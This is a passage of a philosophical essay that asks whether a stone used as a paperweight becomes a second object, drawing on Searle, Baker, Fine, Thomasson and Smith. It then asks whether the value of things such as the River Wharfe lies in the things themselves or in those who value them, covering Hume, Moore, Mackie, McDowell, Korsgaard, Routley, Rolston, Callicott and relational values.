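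The usual reply is that "paperweight" names a role or phase of one thing, as "student" does. Suppose Anna was born in 2005 and started university in 2024. Anna existed in 2010 and in a sense the student did not, but they are the same person. "The student did not exist in 2010" is true if it means that Anna wasn't yet a student, but false if it means that the person who is now a student hadn't been born.

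The second premise is ambiguous in the same way. If it means that the stone wasn't yet a paperweight on Sunday, it is true but doesn't mention a second object. The argument works only if the premise means that the thing on the papers did not yet exist on Sunday, and nobody who thinks this thing is the stone will accept that.

So to settle the matter, we also need to know whether being a paperweight is like being a student or like being a statue. If a sculptor rolls a clay statue into a ball, we say that the statue is gone, but when Anna graduates, we don't say that she is gone. A stone paperweight seems more like a student, because on Friday the woman would say that she had thrown her paperweight into the river, not that it had ceased to exist when she let go of it.

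### Repairs and passengers

Repairs give a better reason for believing in two objects. A screwdriver with a new handle is still the same screwdriver, but the original combination of handle and blade no longer exists. Vieu and colleagues conclude that an artefact can't be the same thing as the physical object that makes it up at any one time. They treat being a home as a role, because a family's home can "jump" from one house to another while both houses go on existing. A house can't jump into another existing building, though builders can replace its bricks one by one.

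By this test, our paperweight looks more like a home. If the woman starts using a mug on Wednesday instead, she may say her paperweight is now a mug, just as she might say her home is now in Leeds. The stone also has no parts she could replace, so the question of repair doesn't arise. The argument is stronger for screwdrivers and ships, although someone who thinks there is only one object could reply that a screwdriver is simply a physical object that can survive a new handle.

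Counting seems to create a similar difficulty. An airline that carries the same man on three flights reports three passengers, but it would be odd to infer that it carried three men. One could say that the airline is counting journeys. Vieu and colleagues therefore give a case with only one event, in which Silvio Berlusconi attends a business meeting both as prime minister of Italy and as president of the company Mediaset. One man is present, but there seem to be two representatives. We can explain this by counting the institutions he represents, without supposing that there are two Berlusconis or a new object attached to him.

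### What each theory implies about the week

On Searle's view, there was still only one object on Monday, which people could now truly describe as a paperweight as well as a stone. Lynne Rudder Baker complains in *Just What is Social Ontology?* that his theory of social reality is "wholly epistemic", meaning that it concerns what we know or think rather than what exists. His remark that something is a social object only "under certain descriptions" invites this complaint. But Searle also holds that being a dollar bill is a further fact about a piece of paper, and that fact isn't merely a matter of what anyone knows.

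Baker herself thinks the stone may *constitute* a paperweight without being identical to it. She thinks each thing has a *primary kind*, which is what it most fundamentally is, and can't stop belonging to that kind without ceasing to exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that when a thing of one primary kind is in the right circumstances, a thing of another primary kind comes to exist, with new causal powers. In *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, she contrasts this with "deflationary" views, on which people have concepts of artefacts but nothing really has the property of being an artefact.

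Baker's examples don't settle whether our stone constitutes a paperweight. She wrote in 2000 that someone who uses an anvil as a doorstop doesn't bring a new thing into existence, because this use doesn't give the anvil whole classes of properties that anvils lack. But in 2013 she wrote that when an ape or monkey uses a thin stick to get insects out of holes, the stick comes to constitute an implement. A stone that holds down papers resembles both examples. A paperweight began to exist on Monday if the stone is like the stick, but if it is like the anvil, Baker agrees with Searle about the number of objects on the desk.

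Borgo and Vieu (2009), in *Artefacts in Formal Ontology*, give more definite dates. On their theory, the paperweight begins to exist when the woman selects the stone on the riverbed and attributes to it the capacity to hold down papers, before it has touched any paper. They compare it with a factory-made knife, which is a knife before it has cut anything. By their rules, the paperweight then lasts at least as long as the stone, so it still exists on Saturday, when the stone is back in the Wharfe.

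If the woman had also chosen the stone on Wednesday for crushing peppercorns, it would also have constituted a pestle. Borgo and Vieu further distinguish a stone from the quantity of rock in it, because the rock would survive crushing and the stone wouldn't. There would then be four things in one place: the rock, the stone, the paperweight and the pestle. They grant that some people will think this approach produces far too many artefacts, and suggest paying attention mainly to "stable" ones, which their creators keep using or at least remember.

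The philosopher Kit Fine offers a different kind of second object. "Qua" is Latin for "as", and a *qua object* is a thing under a qualification, such as the stone qua paperweight. It exists exactly when the stone exists and meets the qualification, and it shares ordinary properties such as weight with the stone. This fits the dates well, because the stone qua paperweight begins on Monday and ends on Friday. But if the qualification were "actually holding down papers", the object would stop existing whenever the woman lifted the stone to take out a letter. Vieu and colleagues argue that a qua object depends on the same underlying thing for as long as it exists. That thing can change, as a man can put on weight, but it can't be replaced. On their view, fitting a new handle replaces the physical object that makes up a screwdriver, so the screwdriver couldn't survive the repair if it were a qua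 object.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Amie Thomasson thinks that a word's meaning includes conditions for applying it, and that if something in the world meets those conditions, what the word names exists. Spoons exist because people have made suitable objects for stirring and eating. Spoons depend on their makers' intentions, but Thomasson denies that a thing must be independent of minds to be real.

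Her account of artefacts requires a maker who largely succeeds in making the intended kind of thing by giving it the relevant features. The woman gave the stone no new features, so on a strict reading she made no paperweight. If we use "paperweight" more loosely for anything that somebody keeps for holding down papers, there was one on her desk. But that paperweight could still have been the stone itself, so showing that an artefact is real doesn't show that it is a second object.

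Some philosophers accept even fewer objects than Searle does. Peter van Inwagen denies that stones and paperweights exist but accepts particles and living organisms. On his view, the woman only moved particles to her desk and back. Simon Evnine accepts artefacts and organisms but denies that lifeless natural objects exist, so he rejects the stone. Most people would find the stone easier to believe in than a separate paperweight.

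| | Began on Monday | Ceased on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | no object, but the stone gained a function | no object, but the stone lost its function |
| Baker, if the stone is like the anvil | no object | no object |
| Baker, if the stone is like the stick | a paperweight | presumably the paperweight |
| Borgo and Vieu | a paperweight | no object |
| Fine | the stone qua paperweight | the stone qua paperweight |
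| Thomasson, read strictly | no artefact | no artefact |
| Van Inwagen | no object | no object |

### The costs of a second object

A 400-gram stone used as a paperweight still weighs 400 grams on kitchen scales. If the stone and the paperweight are two things that each weigh 400 grams, we need to explain why they don't weigh 800 grams together. Baker answers that the paperweight has its weight only *derivatively*, that is, because the stone that constitutes it has that weight. We therefore shouldn't add the two weights, just as we shouldn't add the weight of a loaf to the weights of its two halves.

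This is a fair answer, but it makes the paperweight's contribution harder to identify. A traffic sign can make drivers stop, which a blank piece of metal usually can't, so there is some reason to think the sign has new causal powers. But a paperweight holds down papers by being heavy, and on Baker's account it gets its weight from the stone.

Anyone who believes that the stone and the paperweight are two objects must also explain how they could differ. They would consist of the same particles in the same arrangement, yet the stone would survive Friday and the paperweight, on some theories, would not. The believer can reasonably answer that the paperweight depends on the woman choosing and using the stone. But someone who believes only in the stone also accepts that she chose and used it, and can give that as the reason it was a paperweight that week.

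Critics also complain that some of these theories make it too easy to create things. Dean Zimmerman's example is a piece of driftwood that becomes a coffee table when somebody brushes it off and brings it indoors. *The threat of thinking things into existence* (2020) discusses this worry about Baker, Thomasson and Evnine, whose theories all derive an artefact's essential features from its author's intentions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaphysics*, Baker replies that new things depend on a society's conventions as a whole, not on one person's view.

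This reply works better for traffic signs than for paperweights. Msimang (2014) observes in *Living in One World* that one person can give a rock the function of a paperweight, whereas making someone a president takes collective acceptance. The first person to hold down a sheet of paper with a stone had no convention about paperweights to follow, but her stone did the same job as ours. If Baker allows that she created a new object, then one person's intention can be enough to create one. If not, people can use things as paperweights without creating new objects, and our stone needn't be an exception.

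Fine's theory allows even more new objects. If any qualification will do, the riverbed contained the stone qua wet and the stone qua seen by a heron. His defenders can say that such objects are harmless because they don't require any extra matter. Even so, if the stone qua paperweight needs no more to exist than the stone qua wet does, then the woman's decision to use the stone wasn't a special act of creation.

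Vieu and colleagues defend extra entities partly on practical grounds. They describe their reasons as more about representation than philosophy, and advise leaving out the extra layer in applications that don't need to record functions. A museum may well want one database entry for a stone and another for the tool somebody made of it, but the convenience of two entries is little evidence that the stone and the tool are two things.

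Constitution remains a serious theory of statues and ships, which can outlast some of their materials or be destroyed before them. For a stone that someone picks up, uses as a paperweight for a week and throws away, the role theory explains the same facts without positing a second object.

### Debts, bank money and borders

The one-object view has a different problem when there is no physical object to have the status. Barry Smith gave several examples in his 2003 exchange with Searle. A debt can exist without any written record, and an IOU is only evidence of it. The debt isn't traces in people's brains either, because destroying the traces wouldn't cancel it. The money in a bank account isn't the magnetic marks on the bank's computer, since nobody can buy anything with those marks. And Colorado's border is a mathematical line that doesn't follow any feature on the ground.

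Searle's reply that the citizen, the driver and the taxpayer in his room are all one person doesn't apply to a debt, because Smith's point is that no physical object is the debt. For such cases, Searle says that the act of promising may be over on Tuesday, but the obligation lasts through Wednesday and Thursday. He says that the purpose of such acts was always to create obligations and rights, which don't need a physical object to keep existing. He wants to explain *facts* about institutions, and he thinks it is misleading to treat an obligation as an object like a table.

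He did admit one mistake. In *The Construction of Social Reality* he had said that magnetic traces on computer disks and credit cards were forms of money. He now agreed with Smith that strictly speaking they only *represent* money.

Searle did not concede the case of Colorado's border, arguing that a line without width can be as independent of observers as the edge of any physical object. The comparison isn't quite right, because a table's edge is where the wood stops, but usually nothing physical stops at Colorado's border. He could say instead that countless lines run across that land whether or not anyone thinks of them, and that people have given one of them the status of a border. The border would then have a bearer, though not a tangible one, so it is a weaker example for Smith than a debt.

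Smith (2003), in *John Searle*, calls statuses that coincide with nothing physical "free-standing Y terms", after the formula "X counts as Y in context C". If they exist, there can be a Y without an X. Another of his examples is the equity in a house. Someone who owns a £300,000 house and still owes £200,000 on it has £100,000 of equity, which she can use as security for a loan. The equity depends on the house, but no third of the building is the equity. Searle said that something is a social object only under certain descriptions, and asked what these descriptions describe. A banknote's description describes a piece of paper. Smith argues that Searle has no such answer for equity, debts and companies, so the formula explains only part of social reality, and that records, representations and patterns of activity sustain the rest.

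Smith is right that a debt isn't a physical object under another description. But the fact that some statuses have no physical bearer doesn't show that a paperweight is something separate from the stone used as one.

Debts probably also have bearers, because people owe them and are owed them. If Ann owes Ben £20, the debt may be the relation between Ann and Ben. We use a noun for it, but we also use a noun for Ann's height, and few people think her height is a separate object. A bank deposit is also a debt, which the bank owes to its customer. Smith wouldn't want to reduce debts to a manner of speaking, but this account doesn't do that, because it holds that Ann literally owes the money.

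One objection is that Ben can sell the debt. If a collector buys it, Ann has the same debt but owes it to the collector, so the debt can't just be a relation to Ben. The defender can answer that the rules let the collector take Ben's place, much as a new tenant can take over a lease. Companies are a harder case, because a company can owe money that none of its members owes and can survive the replacement of every member. It is hard to restate everything we say about companies as statements about particular people, so perhaps we should accept that companies are non-physical objects.

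Statuses without a physical bearer therefore give some support to the idea of a small, separate layer of reality. It might contain companies and perhaps debts. It would be separate from any physical object but would still depend on people and what they have done. It would not contain the paperweight, because a physical object, the stone, has that function.

### Further facts

Another of Smith's examples suggests a better way to think about paperweights and debts. A Dutch painting turns up in the Lucca family's cellar in Genoa. After ten years of research, investigators conclude that the family acquired it long ago from its owner in a room in Amsterdam. The family receives its documents only now, but if the investigators are right, it owned the painting throughout the ninety years before anyone found it, when there were no documents. The family's ownership must then rest on something other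 than present records.

Philosophers use the word *grounding* for the relation between a fact and the facts in virtue of which it holds. For example, a shelf is overloaded in virtue of how much is on it and how much it can bear. Being overloaded consists in carrying more than the shelf can bear, so these facts don't cause the overloading through some further process, as a spark causes a fire. Similarly, the Lucca family owns the painting in virtue of what happened in Amsterdam.

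Elizabeth Anscombe described such a series of facts in 1958, in a passage that Smith quotes. A grocer carts a quarter of potatoes to her house and leaves them there. In the right context, he has thereby supplied her with potatoes, and so she owes him money. His supplying them is "brute" relative to her debt, but not relative to the carting. These three facts can all hold without the supplying being another object in addition to the potatoes.

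In *The Ant Trap* (2015), the philosopher Brian Epstein distinguishes between a social fact's *grounds*, which make it hold, and its *anchors*, which set the conditions for its holding. A piece of paper is a dollar bill because the Bureau of Engraving and Printing issued it, so its being issued is a ground. The anchors are whatever makes being issued by the Bureau the condition for being a dollar bill, such as people's acceptance of the monetary system or the passing of a law.

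The River Wharfe gives a clearer example. The stretch at Ilkley was rated Poor in 2025 because of the bacteria in samples of its water. That many bacteria were enough for a Poor rating because regulators had adopted the rating system. Someone who asks why Ilkley was rated Poor usually wants to know about the bacteria, not why regulators count that many as Poor.

The distinction helps Searle explain how a banknote can be money even if nobody has ever thought about that particular note. People only need to have accepted a general condition that the note meets. The distinction also explains how the Lucca family could own a forgotten painting.

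Jonathan Schaffer objects that anchors are simply more grounds. If nobody had accepted the monetary system, the note wouldn't be money, so acceptance seems to be part of what makes it money. Epstein replies that we can apply a social condition to places and times where nobody had accepted it. We might say that a Victorian river was Poor by the present standard, although the Victorians had never heard of it. But the river was not *rated* Poor in 1850, so Schaffer's account seems more natural for ratings. Both philosophers can agree that the rating depends on the bacteria and on people, so we don't need to choose between their accounts to decide whether a rated river is two things.

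The stone was for holding down papers because it was heavy enough and the woman kept it on her desk for that purpose. These facts grounded its function, which probably needed no anchor because she wasn't relying on anyone else's rule.

This function was a further fact about the stone. The argument from unshared properties didn't establish a second object, but it does establish a second fact. On Sunday the stone already weighed 400 grams but was not yet for holding down papers, so its having that weight and its having that function are different facts. Here one can't reply that a single fact played two roles, because nobody thinks that the stone's weight turned into its function on Monday.

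A new fact doesn't require a new object. If the woman takes a heavy dictionary off her desk, the stone may become the heaviest thing on it. That is a new fact about the stone, but she hasn't created an object called "the heaviest thing". The stone's function is like this, except that the fact is partly about her purposes.

Some philosophers hold that a fact wholly grounded in others is nothing in addition to them. Others answer that no fact can hold in virtue of itself, so a grounded fact must be distinct from its grounds. Both sides can still agree about which changes would end the stone's function as a paperweight. It ended on Friday because the woman gave up her purpose, and it would also have ended if the stone had crumbled to dust.

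A legal status can also end without any change to the object that has it. A minister could end the designation of the Wharfe by taking Ilkley off the list of bathing waters, or Parliament could abolish the whole system of designation. On Epstein's account, the minister would remove a ground and Parliament would remove an anchor.

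## Value: in the thing, in the valuer, or between them

If the Wharfe lost its legal status at Ilkley, the people who love the river wouldn't think it had become less valuable. It is harder to say what makes the river valuable, or what would make it less so. Its value could belong to the river itself, come from the people who care about it, or depend on both.

### "Good for swimming" and "valuable"

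In "The Wharfe is good for swimming", swimming is the purpose, and measurements of the water can show how well the river serves it. But good results give a man who hates swimming no reason to go in. Hume's explanation, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his 1751 book on morals, is that usefulness is only a tendency towards some end, and if we didn't care about the end, we wouldn't care about the means.

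Even usefulness depends on the user. Christine Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, points out that a hammer must be heavy enough to drive the nail but light enough for the person swinging it, and that it is useless to a fish. She suggests that a hammer is good only because it is good *for* creatures with arms and hands. Similarly, a river that is good for swimming is good for bodies like ours.

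People can call the Wharfe valuable without saying what it is valuable for. Peter Geach, whom Korsgaard quotes, thought that nothing is simply good or bad, only good or bad *as* something, for example as a hammer. This doesn't help much with rivers, which have no agreed purpose. People who call the Wharfe valuable may mean only that it is useful for many things, but often they mean that it would be worth protecting even if it weren't useful. Philosophers disagree mainly about this last claim.

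### Valuing a river for its own sake

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) reports that people describe intrinsic value as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake". Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that these phrases concern different questions. One is whether someone values a thing as a means or as an end. The other is whether its value comes from the thing itself or from something else, in which case she calls the value *extrinsic*. So people may value a thing as an end even when its value comes from its relation to them.

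Her best-known example is a mink coat. People who want one wouldn't swap it for a warmer plastic parka, and they might list it with travel and peace of mind among the things they have always wanted. But nobody would care about coats if people didn't feel the cold, and a mink coat's value also depends on economics and on what it symbolises.

People often value a river for its own sake because of their history with it. A woman who grew up beside the Wharfe may want it to keep flowing for its own sake, but not feel that way about an identical river in Norway. Green (1996), in *Two Distinctions in Environmental Goodness*, applies Korsgaard's point to environmentalists who say that nature has intrinsic value. They usually mean that it isn't merely a means to human ends. That is a claim about how to value nature, and one can accept it without believing that nature would have value if no one had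 ever existed to value it.

Korsgaard's scheme needs some additions. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, observes that penicillin had instrumental value for thousands of years before anyone discovered what it could do, so instrumental value isn't only a way of valuing things. She also describes a man called Rudolph who values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, rather than for its own sake or for its effects. A family might care in this way about the part of the riverbank where they scattered a grandfather's ashes.

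In *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Tucker denies that the mink coat can have final value. One of his arguments is that a thing can't owe its final value to the value of something else. The coat is valuable partly because it keeps out the cold, and that is valuable only because warmth is. Tucker thinks such examples show *sentimental* value instead.

This argument seems to confuse what explains our care with what we care about. A man may love his wife because she once nursed him through an illness, and the nursing was valuable because health is, but he still loves her for her own sake, not for the sake of his health. Likewise, the woman in Ilkley can love the Wharfe because of her happy childhood without loving it for the sake of that childhood. Tucker could call this sentimental value too, but then sentimental value includes valuing something as an end, which Korsgaard's example was meant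 to allow.

### Hume on what feeling adds

Hume thought that the value people find in things comes from their own feelings. Euclid explained all the properties of the circle but never mentioned its beauty. Hume says this is because beauty is an effect that the figure has on minds like ours, not a quality of the circle. Architects can likewise describe and locate every part of a pillar, but they can't locate its beauty. Until a suitable spectator sees it, the pillar is only a shape with certain dimensions. Taste, he says, produces "a new creation" by "gilding or staining all natural objects" with colours borrowed from feeling.

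Hume argues for a similar view of right and wrong. A mathematician uses known facts about a triangle to work out an unknown one, but we must know every relevant fact about a killing, such as who attacked first, before we can condemn it. Since there is nothing left to discover, he concludes that the condemnation is a feeling. He adds that if wrongness consisted in relations between things, a young tree that grew taller than its parent and destroyed it would be as guilty as Nero, who had his mother killed.

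The tree is a weak example. Unlike the tree, Nero knew what he was doing, and Hume's opponents can count this difference among the facts that matter. The circle is more persuasive, but a thing can have properties that a geometer has no reason to mention. Euclid didn't discuss how well wheels roll, for instance, though circular wheels roll better than square ones.

It is also unclear what the "new creation" would be. Gilding a picture frame adds gold to it, and if feeling worked like that, it would add a property to the river. But Hume says only that feeling raises a new creation "in a manner", and everything in his account of the pillar is either a fact about the pillar or a feeling in the spectator. The pleasure is new, but the beauty we seem to see in the pillar need not be anything beyond these. An unseen river can still please people who might come to look at it, and Hume's pillar example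 doesn't show why that ability couldn't be the river's beauty.

### Moore's two worlds

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that nobody would think it rational to produce beauty in nature apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings. G. E. Moore quotes this claim in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), and replies that he does think it rational. He imagines two worlds, one as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers and sunsets in perfect proportion, and the other a heap of filth. No human being has ever lived in either world or ever could. Moore still thinks it better for the beautiful world to exist. He says we would even have a duty to make the world more beautiful if we could do nothing better with our time. If he is right, a river's beauty has value apart from anyone's enjoyment of it.

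The trouble with Moore's experiment is that the reader's feelings are part of it. He asks us to fill one world with whatever we most admire and the other with everything that disgusts us, and the first is naturally pleasanter to think about. Suppose instead that one of two uninhabited worlds is beautiful only by the standards of creatures whose senses we lack, and that no such creatures exist. Most people would probably find it hard to care which world existed. Moore could answer that we are bad judges of that kind of beauty, but our judgement of his own example also depends on our having the right responses.

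Moore doesn't claim that unseen beauty is worth very much. In a later chapter, *The Ideal*, he writes that by far the most valuable things we know are certain states of consciousness, such as the pleasures of company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects.

Korsgaard rejects even the more modest claim. She argues that goodness is a relation, not a property, so everything good is good for someone, usually a person or an animal. Moore thought that "good for her" could mean only that something is good and she has it, or that it is good that she has it. But a carrot is good for a rabbit and not for a cat, though either can have one. And the obvious reason it is good that the rabbit has a carrot is that carrots are good for rabbits.

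To compare two worlds with different inhabitants, Korsgaard asks which we ought to create if we could. On her view, a happy world is better than a miserable one because it is better for whoever would live there. If Moore's worlds contain no animals as well as no people, there seems to be nobody for whom one could be better than the other. Someone who shares Moore's intuition that one is still better will think this counts against her theory, but her account of the rabbit doesn't depend on intuitions about empty worlds.

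### Mackie's argument that objective values would be too strange

J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that there are no objective values. His "argument from queerness" runs roughly as follows.

1. Ordinary moral judgements claim that some things are objectively good or bad, in a way that tells people what to do whatever they happen to want.
2. Values of this kind would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe.
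3. We could know about them only through a special faculty, utterly unlike our ordinary ways of knowing things.
4. We have no good reason to believe in such values or such a faculty.
5. So there are no objective values, and judgements that claim there are some are false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* calls the second step the metaphysical strand of the argument and the third step the epistemological strand.

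The first premise is fairly narrow. Mackie accepts that people can truly judge things by agreed standards, such as those for grading apples. An apple may belong in the top grade, but the grading rules don't require anyone to want top-grade apples. His argument doesn't count against the Poor rating at Ilkley either. His target is closer to the claim that everyone has a reason to protect the Wharfe, whether or not they care about it. Some people who call the river valuable mean that, but others may mean only that it matters to them and their neighbours.

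The second premise seems strongest if recognising a value must also *move* people to act. But someone in a deep depression can believe that friendship is good without feeling moved to seek it. Defenders of objective values can therefore say that values give people reasons to act without always moving them. Mackie would still ask how a fact about a river could give a reason to a man who wants nothing that the river affects.

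Mackie's opponents also reply that numbers and necessary truths are unlike physical objects, and that we seem to know about them without using our senses. He answered that we should try to explain such things in ordinary terms, and be suspicious of any we can't explain that way. So his argument is less decisive than it first appears, because it relies on a general view of what the world contains. Someone who already believes that numbers exist as non-physical objects has less reason to reject values merely because they are strange.

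### McDowell's comparison with colour

John McDowell replied to Mackie in *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985). He agrees that, in ordinary thought about value, we seem to be sensitive to aspects of the world, and he complains that philosophers who deny this haven't paid careful attention to what such thought is like. But he disagrees that ordinary thought is therefore mistaken.

McDowell's reply compares values with colours. When we call an apple red, we mean roughly that it would look red to people with normal sight in normal light. The apple is still red in a dark cellar, and someone who says it is blue is wrong. We can understand the apple's mass without mentioning anyone's experience, but not its colour, though both are there for us to discover. McDowell suggests that a value may be like the colour, while Mackie seems to assume that a real value would have to be more like the mass.

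McDowell himself points out one important difference between color and value. A red apple causes people to have a certain experience, but we think that a valuable thing *merits* our response. A visitor who feels nothing for a magnificent river seems to be missing something, rather than just to have a different kind of nervous system.

López de Sa (2006) argues in *Values vs. secondary qualities* that McDowell's reply to Mackie has two interpretations. One makes values real but doesn't answer Mackie, while the other answers him but threatens their reality. For example, if a river merits care whatever anyone feels, this looks like the strange demand that Mackie objected to. If the river's value is only its tendency to make people care, then a drug that made everyone prefer concrete channels would apparently make concrete channels more valuable. We could avoid that result by counting only the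 responses of people as they are now, but we would need to explain why those responses should be the standard.

Patkowski thinks critics expect too much of the comparison, which on this reading is meant only to show that values *could* be objective. The comparison shows that something can depend on our responses without being an illusion, but it can't show that values are like this, because an imaginary quality could seem just as real to the people who experienced it.

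### Supervenience and the price of an apple

If two rivers were exactly alike in their water, wildlife, history and relations to people, hardly anyone would accept that one could be valuable and the other worthless. Philosophers say that value *supervenes* on a thing's other features, which means that two things cannot differ in value without differing in some other way.

Supervenience leaves open whether value is a separate property or is identical to some natural one. Two spheres can't differ in volume without differing in surface area, yet volume and surface area are different properties. Two samples also can't differ in whether they are water without differing in whether they are H₂O, but being water and being H₂O are usually taken to be the same property. Hume can accept supervenience too, because a consistent person responds in the same way to things he finds alike in every respect.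 Even Mackie can accept it, since if nothing has objective value, no two things differ in it.

Supervenience is still hard for Moore to explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy*, he held that goodness is simple and unanalysable. If goodness is a property in its own right, he has to explain why it can't vary while everything else stays the same. Geometry explains why a sphere's volume can't change unless its surface area changes. Moore offers no similar explanation because, on Korsgaard's reading, he thinks we simply know by intuition which states of affairs are good.

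We must also decide which other features to include. Suppose an apple in a cold store would sell for 40p on Monday and 50p on Friday, because frost has destroyed a crop in another country. The apple has hardly changed, so its price doesn't supervene on the apple alone. It may supervene on the apple together with the rest of the market, including what buyers want and what else they can buy.

The price is a clear case of extrinsic value, and it is real, since a child with 40p can't buy the apple on Friday. But the apple also has other kinds of value. It is just as nourishing at either price, and a starving man needs it just as much when apples are cheap. If someone says that an apple's value has gone up, we need to know whether they mean its price, its usefulness or something else before we can ask where that value is.

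### The last man

Richard Routley proposed a thought experiment about natural things in a 1973 talk. The last man on earth, who knows that nobody will come after him, sets about destroying every living thing he can. Routley wanted to refute the principle that people may do as they like so long as they don't harm anyone else or do themselves irreparable harm. The last man does nothing wrong by that principle, but most people who hear the story think he does.

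The story is a better test if we leave out the animals. Korsgaard could say that the man wrongs any animal he kills because its death is bad for the animal, and that claim doesn't require nature to have a special kind of value. So suppose the animals are already dead, and the man spends his last afternoon felling the remaining trees and blowing up a waterfall.

Moore can say that the last man destroys something good in itself. Thomas Hill, writing about less extreme cases in 1983, suggested asking instead what sort of person would destroy nature. The last man may show contempt for everything but himself, which would be a fault even if the trees had no value of their own. This explains part of our reaction, though it seems strange to call his act contemptuous unless the trees deserve better.

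Someone who believes that all value comes from valuers can also condemn him. People can care about times when they won't exist, as a woman may want her grandchildren to be happy after she dies. We exist now, and we don't want anyone to destroy the trees in the story. The view that a forest's value depends on people's attitudes doesn't require those people to be present, or even alive, when someone burns it down.

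The last man story is therefore good evidence that many people value nature as an end, because they object to his act even when it can't affect any human interest. But the story doesn't show where nature's value comes from, which is a separate question under Korsgaard's distinction. Someone who has never cared about trees may not object to the act, and the story gives them little reason to change their mind.

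### Rolston and Callicott

Holmes Rolston argued that living things had value before there was anyone to value them. An oak heals its wounds, resists disease and produces acorns. Some conditions are good for it and others are bad, whatever people think. Rolston took the oak to be defending its own life as something worth defending, so he concluded that value does not require a conscious valuer.

Even if drought is bad for the oak, that alone doesn't give anyone else a reason to protect it. A rat-catcher can tell a healthy rat from a sick one without wanting either to live. Korsgaard similarly points out that a steely heart is good for someone who wants to be a professional assassin, but that we needn't help him develop one. Rolston could reply that the rat's life does have value but that people's health matters much more. That view is consistent, but a rat-catcher who sees no reason at all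 to spare the rat would need a further argument to accept it.

His argument also applies more easily to oaks than to rivers. A river doesn't heal its wounds, and it is hard to say what is good for it apart from what is good for the creatures in it. Rolston thought that natural systems were valuable because they produce and support living things. On that view the Wharfe would have value partly because of its fish and alders, but there would be much less reason to think that a sterile river on a lifeless planet had any.

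J. Baird Callicott denied that value can exist without valuers. Drawing on Hume, and on Darwin's account of how moral feelings evolved, he held that people confer value on nature but can still value it for its own sake. He called such value *anthropogenic*, meaning that it comes from human beings, and distinguished this from the *anthropocentric* view that everything else is valuable only for human purposes. Parents, for instance, usually value a newborn baby for itself and not for what it will do for them. Callicott thought we could value species and ecosystems in much the same way.

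This explains well how people can value a river as an end. But "confer" suggests that people give the river a value it didn't already have, and valuing seldom feels like that. The woman in Ilkley thinks she has noticed how lovely the Wharfe is. Whanganui Māori similarly regard their acceptance of duties to their river as a response to what the river already is. Callicott can say that projecting value feels like noticing it, but McDowell's comparison with colour gives us another way to understand the experience.

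People pose a harder problem for the view that value depends on valuers. Langton discusses Maria von Herbert, who wrote to Kant in 1791 after a love affair ended. She told him that nothing attracted her any more and that she almost found herself superfluous. If a person had value only because someone valued her, a woman who didn't value herself, and whom nobody else valued, would have none. Most of us believe she would matter as much as anyone else. We could make an exception for people and still hold that they confer value on rivers. But then some value wouldn't depend on anyone's valuing it, and we would again face Mackie's question about how such value can exist.

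Korsgaard's recent view combines parts of both positions. She thinks value came into existence with life, because some things are good for living creatures, but that we see these things as worth pursuing only from the point of view of creatures who act. So a fact about what suits a rabbit isn't yet a reason to feed it, though an agent who considers the rabbit's good may find a reason there. This view explains the value of food, friendship and clean water well, but is a worse fit for a waterfall on an uninhabited planet. Korsgaard would probably say the waterfall isn't good until there is someone for it to be good for.

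### Relational values

In environmental policy, value that lies between people and things is called *relational* value. In a 2022 assessment of how people value nature, IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, distinguished it from two other kinds. *Instrumental* values concern nature as a means to people's ends, and *intrinsic* values concern nature as worth protecting without reference to people. Relational values concern the meaning of people's relationships with nature, and with one another through nature, such as care, a sense of place or a duty to ancestors. About 74 per cent of the valuation studies IPBES reviewed focused on instrumental values, 20 per cent on intrinsic values and 6 per cent on relational values.

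The category is useful because officials who record only prices and the number of species will miss some of what people care about. The family who scattered the ashes by the Wharfe may not know how to answer a survey that asks how much they would pay for cleaner water. They don't think of that stretch of riverbank as a service that another stretch could provide, and they may not think the place would matter if their family had never existed.

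But critics, including Rogelio Luque-Lora in *The Trouble with Relational Values* (2023), doubt that the category is a clear addition to the other two. One reason for doubt is that "relational" is ambiguous under Korsgaard's distinctions. "Instrumental" describes how we value a thing, while "intrinsic", in the strict sense, describes where its value comes from. "Relational" could describe either of these, or it could mean that we value the relationship itself. If it means that value depends on a relation to people, then usefulness is relational too, since a river is useful only to someone. If it means that people care about the river for the sake of a relationship, Langton had already allowed for that with the example of Rudolph's ring.

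The three labels also overlap. The woman who grew up by the Wharfe values it because of her relation to it, but she values it for its own sake. If a survey makes her choose between "intrinsic" and "relational", she has to leave out a true answer. Some conservationists also worry that talk of relationships will push aside the claim that nature matters apart from people. If no one visits or remembers a river, no one has such a relationship with it, and it is unclear how a purely relational view could justify protecting it.

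The category could survive these objections if IPBES treated it as a list of things that surveys tend to miss rather than as a third kind of value. Officials could then ask the family at Ilkley what they care about and why, without asking whether the value is in the river or in them.

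## Whether people meet a bare object first

Hardly anyone remembers meeting a neutral object, such as a bar of steel or a stretch of moving water, and then giving it a use or a value, though talk of assigning a function or conferring a value seems to describe those two steps. The woman who grew up beside the Wharfe never studied cold water running over gravel and then decided to love it. A child who walks into a kitchen sees chairs and cups, not shapes that need a purpose.

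The two-step picture could be a claim about experience, that people perceive a bare object before they find it useful or valuable. It could also be a claim about what exists, that the object could exist without its use or value, but the use or value could not exist without the object. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a small girl knows her grandmother as Granny for years before she realizes that Granny was once a little girl too, but the woman existed long before she became a grandmother.

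### Husserl's mere things

Edmund Husserl founded phenomenology, the philosophical attempt to describe experience as people have it, before any scientific explanation. He held that valuing is *founded* on perceiving or thinking of something, which means roughly that valuing depends on these acts but they don't depend on it. Someone can see a river without delighting in it, but to delight in a river she has to see, remember or at least imagine one. Lo (2011), in *Der Personbegriff und die personalistische Einstellung in den Ideen II*, describes this dependence in Husserl's early ethics as one-sided and irreversible, and adds that it extends to acts of will.

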